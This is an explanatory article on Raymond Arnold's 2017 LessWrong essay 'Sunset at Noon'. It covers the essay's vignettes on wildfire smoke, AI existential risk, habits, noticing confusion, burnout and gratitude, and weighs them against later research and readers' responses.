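# "Sunset at Noon": Raymond Arnold's essay on living with the risk from AI

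## What is "Sunset at Noon", and what prompted it?

"Sunset at Noon" is a personal essay that Raymond Arnold, who writes online as Raemon, published on the internet forum LessWrong in November 2017. It started when Arnold was sitting in his living room around midday and saw sunlight from the window fall on a coffee cup. The light looked golden, like a sunset at noon, and he found it "achingly beautiful". He gazed at it happily for five minutes and took a photograph at 12:35, but did not ask why noon should look like sunset. Wildfires were burning across northern California, and their smoke had reddened the sun.

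Arnold worked as a community organiser before he began writing essays. According to his LessWrong profile, under the name Raemon, he started organising for the forum in 2011, and his first project was the Secular Solstice, a midwinter gathering of songs and speeches. He later joined the team that runs the site. Hayden Royster describes him as a web developer in *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday*.

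LessWrong began in 2009 with a focus on how to think more accurately, including how to weigh evidence, change one's mind and notice one's own excuses. The people and groups around it call themselves the rationalist community. Many of them worry about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The danger they discuss most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They reason that an AGI could speed up the development of better AI, because AI research is itself intellectual work. The result might be far more capable than any human, and if its goals were not the ones people had meant to give it, people might be unable to correct it.

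Arnold had been reading such arguments for six years by the autumn of 2017, when he wrote "Sunset at Noon". The essay is a series of eight vignettes, which he calls "meandering", rather than another such argument. They range from gratitude and slow habits to wildfire, AI and burnout, with a small puzzle about the coffee cup hidden among them. He says at the start that the essay begins as a true story and becomes more speculative. He expected it to be most useful to people "similarly-shaped-to-me" who were partway through the same journey and wanted reassurance that it led somewhere.

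The archive at GreaterWrong (2017), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists the essay as posted on 21 November 2017 at 2:05 a.m. That time appears to be UTC, which would make it the evening of 20 November in California. The public events behind the essay took place about a month earlier, between 8 and 18 October. Arnold later told a reader that several of his anecdotes had happened within a single week and "felt connected".

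### The fires

The fires broke out on the evening of Sunday 8 October, at the end of the dry season, in winds that at times passed 70 miles an hour. Northerly winds then carried the smoke directly into the Bay Area's urban core, according to AirNow's *October 2017 Northern California Wildfires*, a slide deck on the regional air-quality agency's response. The agency's health advisory for 12 October referred to "unprecedented levels of air pollution" (BAAQMD, 2017). Arnold, who lived a few hours' drive from the fires, smelled smoke on a walk. He thought "huh, weird", decided that somebody was having a barbecue, and learned about the fires a day later.

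The fires were a catastrophe for people closer to them. The state fire service, CAL FIRE (2018), counted more than 170 fires and at least 245,000 burned acres. About 8,900 buildings burned and 100,000 people fled, according to the Associated Press' *California October wildfire death toll hits 44 as man dies* (2017). The man in that headline died on 26 November, so the toll was 43 when Arnold posted the essay. Firefighters had contained the last of the fires on 31 October, according to the Sonoma Index-Tribune's *The timeline of the Sonoma Complex fires*. Arnold writes of smelling the smoke "a couple weeks ago", which suggests that he drafted at least that part well before he published it.

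The essay recounts a Facebook discussion about how the fires began. Logan Strohl, a rationalist writer whom Arnold names as Brienne Yudkowsky, had asked why the flames skipped large areas if wind was spreading one fire across the state. Drought could explain why California was ready to burn, but not why so many places caught fire on the same day. The people in the thread settled on the explanation that high winds had brought down power lines in many places at once and the sparks had landed in tinder. Arnold says he does not know whether this is true.

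It mostly was. In May 2018 CAL FIRE attributed four of the fires to trees touching power lines, as the Petaluma Argus-Courier's *Cal Fire* reported, and in June it traced twelve more to electrical lines, conductors and failed poles. The exception that matters most is the Tubbs Fire, which killed 22 people, half of all the dead. Many had blamed the utility Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) for it. CAL FIRE (2019) found instead that a private electrical system beside a house had started it, and found no violation of state law. Even that exception was electrical, so the Facebook theory survives it. (Counts of the fires that PG&E's equipment started vary a little. CBS News has 16, while Firehouse's *CAL FIRE* (2019) makes Tubbs the only one of 18 major fires with another cause.)

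The thread's account still needs some correction. In most of the twelve cases from June, a tree or limb fell on the lines rather than the wind simply blowing them down, and whether a tree stands within reach of a power line depends partly on upkeep. Courthouse News reported that the state's utilities regulator found PG&E had probably broken at least 50 rules, including rules on inspecting equipment and clearing trees. The regulator's final ruling, CPUC's *Decision Approving Proposed Settlement Agreement with Modifications*, set penalties of $2.137 billion for the company's part in the 2017 and 2018 fires. The strangers on Facebook had identified the physical cause remotely within days, but finding the negligence took a couple of years and investigators on the ground.

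### An alarm that never rings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose writings LessWrong formed around, published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) in the week of the fires, when its title stood out to readers in smoky California. MetaFilter users were already criticizing it in detail on 15 October.

Yudkowsky opens with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room and then let smoke into it. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even once the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky over what may be nothing, so each person stays calm while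 checking the others, and everyone takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong.

From this he concludes that the main function of a fire alarm is to give people permission to leave, rather than to inform them of a fire. A ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People walk out anyway because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so no one will look foolish for leaving.

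He argues that AGI will never come with that permission. There may well be signs that it is close, but each will be arguable, and at no point will it become respectable to say so. He cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off and flew two years later, and Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible and built one three years later. If the people about to achieve these things could not see them coming, outsiders with average knowledge have little hope of doing so. He also describes a conference where a panel of eminent researchers agreed that AGI was very far away. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

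Yudkowsky's historical cases are hand-picked, and one MetaFilter user retorted that AI had been ten years away for longer than they had been alive. Yudkowsky has an answer to that. He claims that "fifty years" feels the same from the inside whether the true figure is fifty or two, not that distant forecasts are always wrong. His survey evidence is weaker. Researchers who were asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave even odds of it happening within 44 years, while others who were asked about every *occupation* said 121. Yudkowsky took the gap as proof that the numbers were close to made up. Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that the second group had first answered a series of questions about particular jobs, and may have given a later final answer to stay consistent with their earlier ones. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had overlooked that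 schools drill children to obey real alarms. If so, people could pick a sign in advance and train themselves to act on it.

### AlphaGo Zero

On 18 October the AI company DeepMind announced a new program for playing the board game Go. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after training on thousands of human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explained that the new one trained on none. It began with an untrained neural network that made random moves. The network played against itself, using a search procedure to look ahead through possible continuations. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the moves and the eventual winner. The improved network and the search together produced better games to train on, and the cycle repeated.

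After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was stronger than "Master", the version that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. DeepMind's chart puts the Lee version at roughly 3,700 on the Elo scale, Master at 4,800 and Zero above 5,000. A 400-point lead on that scale means the stronger player is favored by about ten to one.

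The program was also simpler than its predecessors. It used one network instead of two. Its only input was the positions of the stones, with no hand-designed features, and it dropped the fast random playouts that other Go programs used to judge a position. It ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips, while the version that played Lee used 48. This is old history now, but it was startling in October 2017.

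It startled Arnold because AGI had never seemed quite real to him, even though he had decided about a year earlier that the case for AI risk was sound enough to act on. He writes, "I believed. I didn't alieve." An alief is a gut-level sense that something is so, and it can differ from what a person believes on reflection. For example, someone on a glass floor may know that it will hold and still be unable to step forward. Arnold also held back because most of the arguments he had read relied on metaphor, and he suspected that a clever enough arguer could make an equally persuasive case for something false.

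Arnold writes that AlphaGo Zero made it concrete for him that learning algorithms could improve quickly, that a simpler design could be a better one, and that a system could go from superhuman to far beyond that "in a year". (The announcement came closer to nineteen months after the Lee match.) Once he could see the workings, he felt for the first time the weight of the idea that civilisation might be "cut down in its prime".

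Yudkowsky read the result in much the same way. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), a Facebook post also published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, he treated it as evidence in his long argument with the economist Robin Hanson over whether AI might leap ahead suddenly. Hanson expected progress to depend on large amounts of accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies, but AlphaGo Zero played better without the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky granted that the program "clearly isn't a general AI".

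That concession limits how far the evidence should have moved anyone. Go has fixed rules and no hidden information, and a computer can play millions of games at no risk. Very little else that people do is like that. The result is also relevant to only one part of the case for AI risk, how fast machines can improve, and not to whether a powerful AI would want the wrong things. Arnold's belief rested on other arguments, which he had already accepted, and the Go program made them feel real. That seems a fair use of one vivid example, as long as nobody mistakes it for proof. It also fits Yudkowsky's essay rather well, because Arnold found the warning sign unmistakable while others could still dispute it.

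In the vignette on burnout, Arnold writes that AI "seems around 15% likely to kill everyone in 15 years", or by late 2032. Spread evenly, the risk would be a little over 1% a year. He shows no calculation, and the figure is best read as a report of how worried he was in the autumn of 2017. He also notes that without AI, people would still be dying "for stupid preventable reasons".

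## What does the essay argue, step by step?

Arnold argues mostly by anecdote. He writes that the vignette on gratitude "might have been the entire essay", and after the one on habits he says he could stop there too. He goes on because each skill leads him to a slower or harder one. Feeling grateful took him years of practice, which made him wonder what else years of practice could do. His answer is careful thinking about large problems, which begins with noticing when something does not fit. By then most readers have missed such a clue in the first vignette, as Arnold did.

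### Gratitude and slow habits

Arnold spent a couple of years trying different kinds of gratitude journal. The one that lasted was "Grumps and Gratitudes", in which he and his girlfriend every night shared their complaints and what they were grateful for. He worries that the habit is a bit fragile, because he often forgot it when one of them was travelling.

Arnold argues that people can feel this kind of gratitude even on a bad day. He imagines someone whose insurer has cheated them, whose best friend is angry and whose boss has just fired them, but whose coffee cup still glints nicely in the sun. The universe is mostly dark and empty, he says, and its laws did not guarantee that anyone would exist to enjoy a cup. He got better with practice at noticing such moments as they happened, and he goes on to describe the real cup.

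The next vignette is about why such things take years. Arnold retells a story about a man in India who, from the age of 14, planted a tree every day on a "desert sandbar". Fifteen years later, as Arnold tells it, the sandbar was a forest as large as Central Park. He asks readers whether their next fifteen years will produce anything as good.

The last five years had started badly for Arnold. He had learned from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on clear thinking, that people can break problems into pieces and solve them. He tried many things on that principle, but his life did not change much. An essay that Logan Strohl wrote in 2014 did help. It sorts skills by how hard they are and how long they take.

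| | Quick to learn | Slow to learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | Bug patches, such as an if-then plan for getting out of bed | Tortoise skills, such as overcoming a fear by facing it in small doses |
| **Hard** | Epiphanies, such as grasping what a variable is in algebra | Wizardry, such as using Bayesian reasoning in daily life |

LessWrong had concentrated on epiphanies, and CFAR on whatever fits into a weekend. Strohl thought that people were neglecting tortoise skills, where every step is easy and the hard part is keeping going. Skyler Crossman later turned Strohl's essay into a Solstice speech, *Tortoise Skills*, by AgentyDuck (the name of Strohl's blog) and Crossman. Crossman added driving a manual car and shooting free throws as examples.

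Arnold began to build habits on purpose. The rule that helped him most, from the book *Superhuman by Habit*, was "never miss 2 days". Missing one day was forgivable, but he then had to do the habit the next day. He liked that the rule sounded like a tough but fair coach yelling at him, though he warns that this may be just him.

He compares what followed to walking up a road with a 3% incline. The slope is less than two degrees, so it feels flat, but someone who walked a kilometre a day up it would climb the height of Everest in about ten months. For about two years he thought he was getting nowhere. Then he compared himself with the person he had been five years earlier and found that his life was in order. He was finishing what he set out to do, and he was generally happy, which he credits largely to not pushing himself.

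Slow progress feels the same as no progress while it is happening. Arnold admits that a lack of visible progress can be a warning sign, but he gives readers no way to tell the two apart except to wait a few years and look back. Measurement would help. In 2015 Strohl was trying to write fiction faster, and found that word counts from free writing meant little. A daily set of ten prompts that always took the same form was much easier to time, and within a week Strohl's time for it fell from three hours to 28 minutes. Most of what Arnold wanted to improve could not be timed, but even a yearly note of what he found difficult would have shown him his progress sooner.

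### Four hours of thinking

For years Arnold assumed that he wasn't smart enough for the most valuable work rationalists did. He calls this work Bayesian wizardry, after Bayes's rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. It means thinking deeply and originally with limited time and evidence, while constantly attending to which questions matter most. He still suspects that a few people contribute most of the value, and he says he "clearly wouldn't be in the top tiers" however hard he tried.

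Success with slow, easy skills is little reason to expect success with slow, hard ones, so the argument needs another step, which comes from Strohl's essay. Strohl had learned to prove theorems, read ancient Indian philosophy and follow in blues dancing, and could not think of a skill that didn't break down into quick fixes, moments of understanding and "boatloads of small, consistent efforts". If wizardry breaks down the same way, patient people can learn it piece by piece. Strohl offered this as a hypothesis and allowed that some wizard skills might be hard in every part. Arnold had come to a similar view by talking to people who seemed to have "weird magic" and beginning to see the smaller skills that made it up.

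So in early 2017, when Anna Salamon of CFAR was encouraging people to set aside time to think, he spent four hours thinking about existential risk. The result was almost certainly Raemon's *What Should the Average EA Do About AI Alignment?* (2017), posted that February. (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited time and money.) The post lists suggestions for people like him, "pretty smart but not extremely smart". Those without technical skills could donate 1% or more, help AI safety organisations with routine work, or take on projects that would train them to spot what needed doing. Programmers could learn machine learning well enough to join a leading AI company and influence it from inside.

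Arnold thought these were probably the most valuable four hours he had ever spent, because people he respected had cited the post a few times. The comments under it are better evidence of its value. Some readers were discussing why good ideas in the movement went unused, and one of them promised to publish a list of open projects by 25 March or pay another £100. The list appeared that day. But Arnold had not repeated the post's success by November, and he wondered whether he had used up the easy insights.

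### Noticing confusion

Arnold argues that careful thinking needs a trigger. Yudkowsky treats "noticing confusion" almost as a sacred phrase in his writings, but Arnold got little out of it for his first five years or so as a rationalist. He explains that confusion is faint. When a piece of evidence doesn't fit, a person feels that something is slightly wrong, then ignores the evidence or explains it away with the nearest cliché.

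His simplest example comes from a CFAR checklist. Someone who thought they were flying on Thursday got an email on Tuesday reminding them of their flight "tomorrow". They found this odd but brushed it aside. A minute's checking would have shown which date was wrong. Other cases take far more work, such as a murder trial where the evidence does not quite fit the suspect and the jury wants to go home. Arnold therefore thinks that noticing can be a tortoise skill, but that acting on what one notices takes some wizardry.

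Confusion is also different from surprise. Arnold told Strohl years later that lightning surprises him because it is rare, but doesn't confuse him because he has an explanation for it.

Strohl had been writing about how to train this kind of attention since at least September 2014, the date LessWrong's index page *Noticing* gives for "What It's Like to Notice Things". *A short account on Noticing* quotes Strohl's reason for starting with noticing, which is that techniques are no use "if you miss all the opportunities to apply them". A person picks one fleeting sensation and makes a small gesture, such as tapping their fingers, whenever they catch it. At first they change nothing else. The tapping marks the sensation as important, so they catch it sooner and more often, and can then attach a response to it. Strohl learned to empathise with strangers this way, starting with a month of tapping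 at any flicker of curiosity about another person.

Having a real example to study helps with noticing. In *Training Regime Day 8* (2020), Mark Xu compares noticing to hunting for brown mushrooms on a brown forest floor. After finding one by searching, the hunter crouches and looks at it from all sides before going after the next. Arnold thinks "huh, weird" moments are valuable for the same reason, and that they are scarce. Six years later, Strohl questioned whether they are scarce and challenged him to find three small confusions in the room he was in. Arnold found a plant wiggling because of a fan, and a pattern of scattered light that he couldn't explain even though he had studied light scattering. He partly conceded, but said he had meant confusions with something at stake.

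His own specimen was the smoke that he had put down to a barbecue. He maintains that this was the most likely explanation given what he knew, and he is probably right. But one more clue could have overturned it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the smell alone favours a barbecue over a wildfire by 200 to 1. The probability of a wildfire is then 1/201, or about 0.5%. Now add orange light at noon, and say that it has a probability of 0.001 if the smoke is from a barbecue and 0.5 if it is from a wildfire. Bayes's rule multiplies the old odds by the ratio of those probabilities:

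(1/200) × (0.5/0.001) = 2.5

The odds are now 2.5 to 1 in favor of wildfire, a probability of 2.5/3.5, or about 71%. Someone who dismisses the light as a quirk ignores evidence that multiplies the odds by 500, and stays at 0.5%.

The result depends heavily on how unusual the light is. If orange noons occurred on one barbecue day in a hundred, the probability of a wildfire would be only 20%, and a dirty window would explain the light too. That is still enough to justify checking the news. Arnold does not say whether he saw the cup before or after he smelled the smoke, so he may not have had both clues when it mattered, though either could have prompted him to look for the other.

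Arnold did better the next time, after reading Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms. He was at a friend's house when the room began to smell faintly of gasoline. Everyone said "huh, weird" and went back to work, much like the students in the smoke experiment. Arnold protested that they had all just read about people who do this, and got them to search the room and suggest explanations. They found nothing and the smell went away. He concedes that it "was not the most symbolically useful anecdote", but it shows how such checks usually turn out, since most odd smells are harmless. Checking is still worthwhile because it takes only a few minutes and could prevent a fire.

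### Burning out

Arnold argues that people who get good at noticing fires will notice a lot of them. He lists the risk from AI, deaths from preventable causes, and a civilisation so dysfunctional that simple problems become intractable. For three years, he writes, the rationality and effective altruism movements made him less happy and more stressed in ways that were "clearly unsustainable and pointless". Any one of these fires was enough to break his "grim-o-meter".

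The word comes from Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, whose series *Replacing Guilt* includes a post called "Detach the grim-o-meter". Soares describes an inner gauge with perhaps twelve settings, which many people dutifully try to match to the state of the world. He thinks this is a terrible plan, because a gauge that tracked billions of lives would stay at maximum permanently and couldn't help anyone decide when to try harder. Soares says grimness is useful for buckling down to the work immediately in front of a person, but they should let it go when they have a chance to rest, and that they can look squarely at the bad things in the world "and then go on a picnic".

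Arnold's practical advice is to guard one's slack, meaning spare time, money and energy. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose essay made the term popular among rationalists, defines it as "the absence of binding constraints on behavior". One way to lose it, he warns, is to think of every dollar as a fraction of a life saved, until nothing is left to relax with. He allows for emergencies, but says that "most times are ordinary" and call for an ordinary effort.

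The better argument for slack is that Arnold's estimate covers fifteen years, and nobody can work at full effort for that long. Someone who burns out after three years can't help for the other twelve. An argument that relies on these being ordinary times is weaker, because a reader who puts the chance of human extinction at 15% might well reply that they are not.

Readers of Mowshowitz's essay pointed out that engineers have a similar problem with queues. In the simplest mathematical model, the average job takes 1/(1 − load) times as long as it would in an idle system. That is 2.5 times as long at 60% load, ten times at 90% and twenty times at 95%. One reader recommended running at about 60%, and another looked for the source of that figure and mostly found 80% instead. The exact figure hardly matters because people are not servers, but the steep rise near full load explains why one delay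 can wreck a week with no gaps.

Arnold offers much less help with the feelings themselves. He says he has no principled way to fit all of this together, only "crude coping mechanisms", which means he stops feeling things when they seem overwhelming. He later took up an alternative, deliberate grieving. Even if the coffee cup turns out to be golden because the world is burning, he still recommends gratitude to anyone who values being happy.

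### The puzzle and the forest

In the vignette on confusion, Arnold asks whether readers can point to a place earlier in the essay where they had a chance to practise noticing confusion. He gives the answer in the last vignette, where he says that sunsets do not happen at noon. He had written down his thoughts about the cup almost word for word, so readers had about as good a chance of noticing as he did. He awards bonus points to anyone who noticed and more to anyone who wondered why.

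One reader took "sunset at noon" for poetic licence and was puzzled that the photograph of the forest was, according to its caption, of a different forest. Another suspected the sandbar, and wrote the guess in a simple letter-swapping cipher to avoid spoiling the puzzle. This reader asked what a "desert sandbar" was and how one could be big enough for a forest the size of Central Park.

Arnold's version of the story is wrong in several places. The planter is Jadav Payeng, a member of the Mising people of Assam, and the sandbar is in the Brahmaputra River. He started in 1979, after a flood washed hundreds of snakes onto the bare sand and they died in the heat, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *This tribesman planted a forest in India that’s bigger than Central Park*. According to Mongabay's *Man plants forest becomes film star* (2014), he started in 1980 as a labourer on a government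 planting project and stayed on alone when the project was abandoned halfway. The forest covers 550 hectares, considerably more than Central Park's 340 or so, and took around 35 years, not 15. Tigers, rhinos and elephants live there now, according to Mongabay's *One man plants forest larger than Central Park* (2014). Payeng was 51 that year, so he would have been about 16 when he began.

Arnold's moral about small, steady efforts still holds, but his challenge to readers is weaker, because it asks them to match in fifteen years what took Payeng 35. Planting one tree a day also doesn't explain the forest. Over 35 years it comes to about 12,800 trees, or 23 per hectare, which is thin for a forest that shelters elephants. Payeng must have planted much faster than that, or the trees must have done much of the spreading themselves, as they also do in Arnold's version. A forest that seeds itself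 grows faster as it gets bigger, while a road with a 3% incline rises the same three metres in every hundred. Arnold uses both to illustrate habit, but the slow, even progress he describes sounds much more like the road.

So the readers who missed his puzzle had found a real anomaly, and apparently one that he had not planted.

### Does gratitude get in the way of asking?

Gratitude and vigilance both begin with stopping to pay attention to something small, but vigilance also involves asking questions about it. Arnold spent five minutes with the cup, which was more than enough time to look up the weather. He even thought the gold was weird. But he had practiced gratitude for years, so he spent the whole time enjoying the light and never asked why it was gold.

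In Arnold's defence, a person can easily enjoy the light for four minutes and spend the fifth finding out where it comes from, and he clearly thinks the cup is no less pretty once they know. He also has reason to think cheerfulness helps people stay vigilant over the long run, because he could not sustain the way he lived in the years that made him miserable. This is sound advice on how to feel about a danger one already knows about.

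It is less useful against a danger that one has not yet spotted. Arnold ends with someone who lives an hour from a fast-moving wildfire and whose survival depends on acting on a faint "huh, weird". For that person, five happy minutes with a coffee cup could be a serious mistake. Arnold never says which habit, enjoying the moment or noticing what is odd, should take priority when they conflict. Strohl's if-then plans would partly fix this. A plan such as "If I think that something beautiful is weird, I will ask why before I go back to enjoying it" is easy to practise and has almost no downside.

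Arnold's coping mechanism is a bigger problem than his gratitude. Confusion is a quiet feeling, and it can be the first sign that something is wrong. Someone who habitually shuts out whatever feels overwhelming may shut out confusion too, particularly if what is wrong is terrible. Soares's approach carries less of that risk because he asks people to keep looking at the fire and change only how grim they are about it.

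## How did readers respond, and does the advice hold up?

Most commenters on LessWrong liked the essay, mainly for its advice on habits. A moderator who featured it on the site had thought of a habit as a kind of policy, so that someone who eats a snack whenever they especially want one will end up eating a lot of snacks. After reading the essay, they thought habits shape the course of a life far more than any single project does. The moderator would not have featured reminiscences like this if someone wrote them every other week, but thought one written every five years or so was likely to pick out what had mattered. Arnold replied that habits were the part he was "by far most confident in".

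Hardly anyone discussed being afraid of AI. Several people wrote about skill instead. One had been in the community for over seven years and felt like a yellow belt in rationality, able to "talk a good game" but not to put it into practice. Arnold answered that people were still working out which skills mattered most and how to teach them. Two others were sure that people can learn to weigh evidence intuitively, which is part of what Arnold calls Bayesian wizardry. One credited prediction markets with much of their own improvement, and the other admitted they could not prove that the skill exists.

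Another reader had started new habits and wrote that "this time they actually seem to stick". They credited the rule about never skipping twice, which they called a superpower. This is encouraging, but the reader had only just started.

The essay made one reader "deeply sad", because they could not see comparable gains in their own life. They had moved long distances for financial stability and had underestimated how much they would lose in friendships. They thought most of their other improvements came from getting older. Arnold agreed that he would have matured somewhat anyway, but he thought his own gains came mostly from trying things. He also thought he would have tried fewer things without the rationalists, though he can't check that.

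### What happened to the habits

The habits Arnold listed had lasted for years when he wrote the essay, but they later failed, "most concretely during the pandemic" and then when he moved to different houses. He explained this six or seven years after the essay appeared, when a reader complained that he should have posted a comment about habits more prominently. Arnold said the complaint was fair. He had thought about adding the failures to the essay but wasn't sure how, and a new version, drawing on twice as many years, was still on his to-do list.

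The reader who complained had kept some habits for years and had formed them differently. They wrote, "I skip twice all the time", and said this did not harm their long-term momentum.

The best-known study of the question is *How Are Habits Formed* (2010) by Phillippa Lally and colleagues. For twelve weeks, 96 volunteers tried to eat, drink or do something of their choice every day after the same cue, such as breakfast, and rated how automatic it felt. The ratings rose quickly, then levelled off. Among the 39 people whose ratings fitted that curve well, the median time to get within 5% of the plateau was 66 days. Individual estimates ranged from 18 to 254 days, but the upper figure is an extrapolation because the study lasted only 84 days. Missing one day made no material difference. Singh and colleagues later pooled 20 studies of health habits in *Time to Form a Habit* (2024) and found similar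 medians of 59 to 66 days.

These results support Arnold's view that one missed day is forgivable, but Lally's finding is about single misses and isn't evidence that the damage starts on the second day. The rule is also an odd measure of consistency. Someone who exercises every weekday and rests at weekends breaks it every week, despite exercising more often than someone who keeps it by exercising every other day. It probably works best as a slogan that gets people moving again after a lapse, and Arnold said that its tone was what helped him.

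The research also makes his image of a road with a 3% incline look too hopeful, because a walker who stops keeps the height they have gained, while someone who stops exercising soon loses fitness. Lally's volunteers tied each behaviour to a cue in their day, and a pandemic or a new house can remove many such cues at once, so anyone who follows Arnold's advice will probably have to rebuild some habits after a move. He may still have kept the broader change he described, of being someone who finishes what he sets out to do, though a twelve-week study is too short to test this.

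### Does gratitude work?

Arnold recommends gratitude partly because it is "peer reviewed and hopefully hasn't failed to replicate". The benefit has replicated, but it is small. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of gratitude interventions on well-being across cultures* (Choi, Cha and colleagues, 2025) combined 145 papers covering 24,804 people in 28 countries. Gratitude exercises improved well-being by 0.19 standard deviations, so the average person who did one would score higher than about 58% of the people who didn't, where 50% would mean no effect. The benefit was larger in randomised trials, which is reassuring because weaker studies usually produce inflated estimates.

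The measured benefit of gratitude exercises depends on what researchers compare them with. *A Mobile App–Based Gratitude Intervention's Effect on Mental Well-Being in University Students* reports that the first review of the subject, which covered 12 studies, found that gratitude exercises worked better than writing about daily hassles but no better than any other control task. In *Positive Psychology and Gratitude Interventions*, a randomised trial of daily lists, the gratitude group did better than a group asked to list neutral events, but only on positive emotion. People in the neutral group had also been writing down the nice parts of their day.

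Dang, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *The efficacy of seven gratitude interventions for promoting subjective well-being*, tested several exercises on 1,155 Americans and then on another 1,579. They compared the exercises with four controls: doing nothing, listing events, listing interesting events and listing hassles. People spent under four minutes on average on the gratitude exercises and rated their mood straight afterwards. Writing a letter or text message to someone they were grateful to made people feel more grateful than writing a list did. A plain gratitude list raised positive emotion more than doing nothing, but not significantly more than a list of interesting events in either study. In the first study, though, people who wrote a gratitude list reported less negative emotion than any of the control groups.

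*A multinational megastudy of the effects of gratitude practices on subjective well-being* (Coles, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared six short practices with three control tasks in 10,696 people from 34 countries. The practices immediately raised positive emotion by 0.37 standard deviations, optimism by 0.24 and life satisfaction by only 0.12. The effects varied so much between countries that only the gain in positive emotion could be expected in a country picked at random.

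Half of Arnold's nightly "Grumps and Gratitudes" is a list of hassles, and in both of Dang's studies, people who listed hassles ended up with less positive emotion than people who did nothing. But they typed their complaints into an online survey, while Arnold told his to a girlfriend who could sympathise, and then moved on to gratitudes. Dang and colleagues did not test hassles and gratitudes together. A couple who find that the grumps outweigh the gratitudes could easily drop the grumps.

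None of this tests Arnold's more interesting claim, that after years of practice he became better at noticing chances to be grateful as they happened. One reader, apparently the same one the essay saddened, had tried several kinds of daily journal without success and felt bad whenever it was hard to think of anything to write. Noticing a "Nice Thing" in the moment and savouring it did work for them, and they were surprised how often it was trees, flowers or a strong wind on a sunny day. This is much closer than journaling to what Arnold did with the coffee cup.

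Other people have felt worse after gratitude exercises too. *Individual Differences in the Affective Experience of Writing a Gratitude Letter* (2025) sorted 487 letter writers into three groups by how their moods changed, and labelled one group "Backfired". The method, k-means clustering, always produces as many groups as researchers ask for, and ordinary mood swings would put some people in a group that got worse. So some people felt worse afterwards, but the study doesn't show that the letter was the cause. *Gratitude and savoring interventions for older adults*, a review of small studies with 1,114 participants in total, found that savouring helped about as much as gratitude did. Someone who hates keeping a gratitude journal therefore loses little by switching to savouring, such as looking at trees.

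### Distress among people who work on AI risk

Neither Dang nor Coles measured fear of a catastrophe, and an exercise that lifts someone's mood for an afternoon may do little for a person who expects everyone to die. A survey of 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes gives some evidence of what troubles people in this field. Spencer Greenberg, who researches psychology and decision-making, described it on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The median person reported six psychological problems, and just over half said these problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder. Most were still functioning but struggled to rest, stay motivated and set limits on their work.

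The sample is small and self-selected, so people who were struggling may have been more likely to respond. It also includes people from causes other than AI safety. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the figures with studies of doctoral students and postdocs that a chatbot had found.

| Problem | Survey of 80 | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
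| Impostor syndrome | 60% | 42% had such thoughts frequently |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% in one study, 17% in another |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24%, during the pandemic |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 27% in one study, 24% in another |
| Considered leaving | 45% (or cutting back) | 51%, because of mental health |

The commenter doubted that working to prevent the end of the world is unusually harmful to the people who do it. The idea that people suffer because their work is so important is "surely partly true, but it's also flattering", they wrote, and long hours and competition for status might explain much of the distress. Another commenter replied that academics have bad pay and no job security, while AI safety is well funded, so if people in AI safety are just as unhappy, there must be some other cause.

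That reply would be good if jobs in AI safety were secure, but many are not, and people who go from one short post to the next have other worries besides extinction. The first commenter cited an estimate of about 1,100 full-time jobs at AI safety organisations in 2025, and a forecast of 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026, many of them lasting only a few months. MATS, one of the main fellowships, has recently accepted 4–7% of applicants.

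The comparison can't show how much of the distress comes from AI itself, because the studies asked different questions. "Anxiety or worry", for instance, includes much milder distress than the symptoms of an anxiety disorder. But the survey does suggest which parts of Arnold's essay are likely to help. Trouble switching off was the most common complaint, while burnout affected 59% and guilt 56%. His advice to guard one's slack is aimed at these problems. Fear of death came last, at 22%. Gratitude won't make anyone's job more secure, however, so if insecure jobs are a large part of the trouble, employers and funders will have to fix that.

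People looking for help with this kind of fear would probably not have found the essay. Scammell and DivineMango (2023) compiled dozens of posts, techniques and therapists for people distressed by the prospect of superintelligent AI. They left out "Sunset at Noon", though they listed Arnold for his later practice of deliberate grieving. Their list offers much of the same advice under other names, for example in Soares's series on guilt and in a post where Anna Salamon argues that AI is an emergency, but not one that most people can help with by exhausting themselves. Even Logan Strohl, whose ideas the essay relies on, did not read it until six years later and felt embarrassed about that. There is little evidence that the essay influenced many people beyond the moderator's decision and a few grateful comments.

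### Questioning the dread itself

Arnold takes the danger as given and asks how to live with it. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks many young people on LessWrong are more frightened than they need to be. He published *You will be OK* on 1 January 2026, in response to a post about turning 20 in a "probable pre-apocalypse". He argues that people who can't affect the probability X of doom should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. Americans and Russians lived for decades with a real chance of nuclear war and got on with their lives. He recommends taking sensible precautions against risks that people can reduce, such as wearing a seatbelt in case of a car crash, and then not thinking about those risks.

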